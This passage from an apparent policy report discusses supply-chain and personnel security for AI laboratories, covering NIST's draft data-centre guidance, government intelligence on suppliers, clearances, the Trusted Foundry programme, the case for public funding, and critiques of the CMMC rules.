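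It covers the training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and services that suppliers provide. TechInformed notes that it should inform customers' questions and requirements for vendors. This is probably its main value to a small laboratory, because a large cloud provider may ignore one customer's questionnaire but has reason to prepare answers to questions that eight governments have endorsed.

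NIST's draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, covers the computing environment of AI data centres and leaves the supply chain, personnel, buildings and power systems to a separate effort. The July 2026 version is an initial draft, and comments on it closed on 25 September. Private organisations may use it voluntarily. Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that AI data centres have no established security standards of their own.

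The draft describes a three-way "trust dilemma" that contracts with data centres have to solve. The owner of a model needs to keep its weights from the data centre operator, the operator needs protection from malicious code that customers bring in, and users want their data kept from both. Guo and Tomlinson also warn that traditional audits only show compliance at one moment, while AI systems change constantly. They suggest that operators provide continuous evidence of compliance, which a laboratory could request instead of an annual report.

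### Classified intelligence about suppliers

A government may know from intercepted messages or an informant that a foreign intelligence service controls a certain company. To use this knowledge, a laboratory would give an agency the names of the suppliers it was considering. The agency would search its files and brief the laboratory's cleared security officer in a secure room, or it might send a short unclassified warning not to use the firm, without giving the reason.

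The benefit depends on how much the agency is willing to disclose. In the earlier example, about one in 270 of the bidders who passed the ownership checks was still a front company. If the agency knew about half of these fronts and always warned the laboratory, the figure would fall to about one in 540. If it withheld warnings about four out of five of the fronts it knew about to protect its sources, the figure would be about one in 300. The laboratory would hear "nothing to report" in nearly every case and could not tell whether the agency knew of nothing or was withholding a warning.

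Secrecy also makes errors hard to correct, because a wrongly accused supplier never learns of the accusation. The agency may also have a conflict of interest. Switzerland's intelligence service, for example, knew who owned Crypto AG and kept quiet because it benefited from the arrangement. A laboratory should therefore treat a warning as a strong reason to avoid a supplier, but should not take the absence of a warning as approval.

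### Clearances and counterintelligence

A security clearance allows staff to receive classified warnings. It also involves checks that a private employer can't make, because they rely on government records and investigators with official powers. In the United States, a company can get clearance only if a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it, usually because a contract requires access to classified information. The government then examines the company's foreign ownership and investigates each person who needs access.

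This system protects the government's secrets, but a laboratory's weights and training methods are normally private property, so a laboratory without classified contracts may have no sponsor. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes vetting adapted to people with access to sensitive AI capabilities. This vetting could use government records without classifying the research, but a government would have to decide who qualifies, who pays and how a rejected person can appeal.

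Clearances do not reliably stop insiders. Edward Snowden, who copied large numbers of NSA documents in 2013, worked for a contractor and held a top-secret clearance. The laboratory would still need to limit what each cleared person can access.

Counterintelligence officers can help after someone has become suspicious. If a repair technician reports that someone claiming to be a market researcher offered money for photographs of the server room, the laboratory can warn its staff and check its door records. The FBI in the United States, or MI5 in Britain, may know that the same person approached two other laboratories, and can seek legal authority to monitor that person.

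A government agency's aims may conflict with the laboratory's. Officers may want a suspected spy to stay in place so they can identify others, while the laboratory wants to remove the suspect's access that day. It is best to agree in advance that the laboratory can always cut off access to its most sensitive compartments. Researchers may also hesitate to report a foreign colleague's odd behaviour if they expect a criminal investigation, so the laboratory needs an internal contact who can assess minor concerns first.

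### The Trusted Foundry programme

The US Department of Defense set up the Trusted Foundry programme in the early 2000s to buy sensitive chips from factories it had vetted. A defence agency now accredits companies for each stage, including design, mask-making, manufacturing, packaging and testing, so a customer can use only vetted companies from the design files to the finished chip.

Laboratories without government contracts generally can't use the programme, and it would not supply a leading accelerator anyway. GlobalFoundries took over the IBM factories that originally served the programme in 2015, and stopped developing 7-nanometre chips in 2018. Even those chips would be less advanced than today's AI processors. In 2024 the US government awarded Intel up to $3 billion to make more advanced chips for defence customers, which may eventually narrow the gap.

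The programme would be more useful for simple parts that do not need the newest manufacturing process, such as the device that limits how fast data can leave a weight enclave and the encryptors on links between buildings. Laboratories need few of these parts, and a great deal depends on each one, so they would be sensible to start with if the government opened the programme to AI laboratories. Laboratories would still have to trust the American government, which would suit some better than others.

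### Why companies may spend too little

A company weighs the cost of security against its own losses, but much of the harm from a theft may fall on other people. Suppose a set of supplier checks costs $100 million a year and lowers the annual chance of theft by a state by ten percentage points. A theft would cost the company $400 million and the rest of society $3 billion. The checks would save the company an average of $40 million a year, so it would not pay for them, even though they would save the company and the rest of society a combined $340 million a year.

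The same problem arises between laboratories. If one pays a chip designer to add a security feature, its rivals can buy the improved chip without sharing the cost.

The argument for public funding is weaker for basic measures. Closing former contractors' accounts costs little and protects the laboratory from ordinary criminals, so public money would pay for something the company should do anyway. A government can require expensive measures instead of funding them. A requirement puts the cost on the companies that profit from the models and applies equally to all domestic competitors, but it gives foreign rivals an advantage and may write a poor design into law, where it is hard to change.

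Three kinds of public support could deal with the more expensive measures:

- **Public funding:** In the example, a payment of just over $60 million a year would make the checks worthwhile for the laboratory. The government should pay for evidence of results, such as an independent test, because a company could otherwise relabel existing spending.
- **Partnerships:** Laboratories, chip designers and agencies could share the cost of developing a security feature, and report supplier breaches to one another through a common channel.
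- **Trusted component sources:** A government could fund a centre that inspects chips for many buyers. At the earlier estimate of $3 million to image one accelerator chip, ten buyers would pay $300,000 each. The designer could give its files to the centre without showing them to any customer.

If every laboratory relied on the same inspection centre, an attacker who corrupted it could compromise all of them at once. Laboratories should therefore keep doing their own checks on arrival, even for parts the centre has approved.

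*AI Security Priorities* bases its support for these ideas on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts, followed by a workshop. Participants ranked information sharing second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness, and public-private partnerships sixth for importance. None of the ten most important priorities is specifically about vetting suppliers, although several, such as confidential computing, would reduce the need to trust them.

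The paper discloses substantial commercial interests. Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to laboratories and governments. Lahav and Nevo co-founded the company and own shares in it. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendations on audits, partnerships, standards and testing could expand Irregular's market. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and workshop. Another contributor, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents and could gain from the chapter on agent monitoring.

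RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias. Their review makes the paper more trustworthy, but it can't show which priorities a different group would have chosen. This limitation affects the case for sharing intelligence least, because only governments can provide the intelligence. The paper doesn't independently support RAND's framework, since Brass-Gershovich and Steratore worked on both.

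### What the critics get right

The CMMC programme shows how costs can defeat a supplier rule. From 10 November 2026, private assessors would have had to inspect contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information. In *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (Lopez, 2026), the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, cites "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses, and says there were too few assessors to finish in time.

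More than half of the 1,100-odd responses to the department supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Many came from companies that would have had to pay, so this doesn't show that the inspections were useless. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, argues against loosening the standard. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force has since outlined short- and medium-term changes.

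Fixed costs are hardest on small laboratories. A programme that costs $2 million a year takes 0.5 percent of a $400 million budget but 20 percent of a $10 million one. SB 53 deals with this by putting most duties on large companies, but a revenue threshold can leave out a small laboratory with a valuable training method. It would be better to base the strictest duties on what a laboratory holds and to subsidise small laboratories subject to them.

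Rules can also produce paperwork without improving security. SC Media reports that Davies wants CMMC to rely less on assessments at a single point in time. During the pause, the department relies on companies' own assessments and on checks led by the government. McGuireWoods (2026) notes that contractors must still protect federal data and report incidents. But companies have a reason to assess themselves generously, and the allegations about Delve suggest that an outside auditor does not always help. Unannounced technical tests of a few suppliers would probably reveal more than certificates from all of them.

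Government help may give the state influence over research. An agency that vets staff can decide who works on the most advanced models, and one that pays for security may expect early access to results. A laboratory that depends on a clearance or a subsidy will find it harder to refuse such demands. Written limits can reduce this risk. They could, for example, let the agency advise on suppliers without seeing any research, and let people who fail vetting appeal to a separate body.

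Nationality rules also exclude useful people and products. Normally only American citizens can hold a US clearance. If 240 of the example laboratory's 600 staff were citizens of other countries, requiring a clearance for the training methods compartment could bar some of its best researchers from that work. Any who left the laboratory as a result might join foreign competitors.

*FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American cloud companies might bear the cost of a transceiver ban. Chinese experts quoted in *FCC votes to bar devices with components from Chinese firms* (Ma, 2026) call the FCC's rule on parts political rather than evidence-based. The article appeared in a Chinese state newspaper, which has an interest in that view, but the complaint has some basis because governments rarely publish the intelligence behind a ban. A government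 could answer part of this complaint by letting a supplier submit designs and samples for inspection, though Huawei's experience in Britain shows that inspection may take years and provide only limited assurance.

### Laboratories and suppliers outside the United States

A laboratory in London, Paris or Seoul usually can't obtain American clearances or use the Trusted Foundry programme. It has to rely on its own government, which may know less about hardware suppliers. The March guidance shows that several allied governments agree on the questions to ask, but they may not share the classified answers. Agreements to recognise other countries' clearances can help on joint defence projects. A similar arrangement for AI would let laboratories in different countries use the same vetted contractors.

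These laboratories also depend on American decisions about chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes a November rule that restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. A laboratory that rents computing power abroad should check where the provider's machines are and whether the provider can still replace them, because a rule aimed at someone else could cut off the service even if the laboratory has vetted the provider thoroughly.

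The American government also restricts what suppliers can sell to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that section 1532 of the act bars the Department of Defense from using AI from the Chinese firms DeepSeek and High Flyer, or from certain countries. The ban applies to the department's purchases, so a private laboratory may still study those models unless its contracts forbid it.

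For a laboratory outside the United States, the American government could also be an attacker, as the NSA's interception of Cisco equipment shows. The EU or Britain can require more from suppliers that sell there, but neither can exempt American companies from duties under American law, such as assisting in surveillance. A European laboratory worried about this can control its own encryption keys and log-in system, and use American chips behind a data-limiting device from a European maker. It would still have to trust the chips, for which no European factory can yet make replacements.
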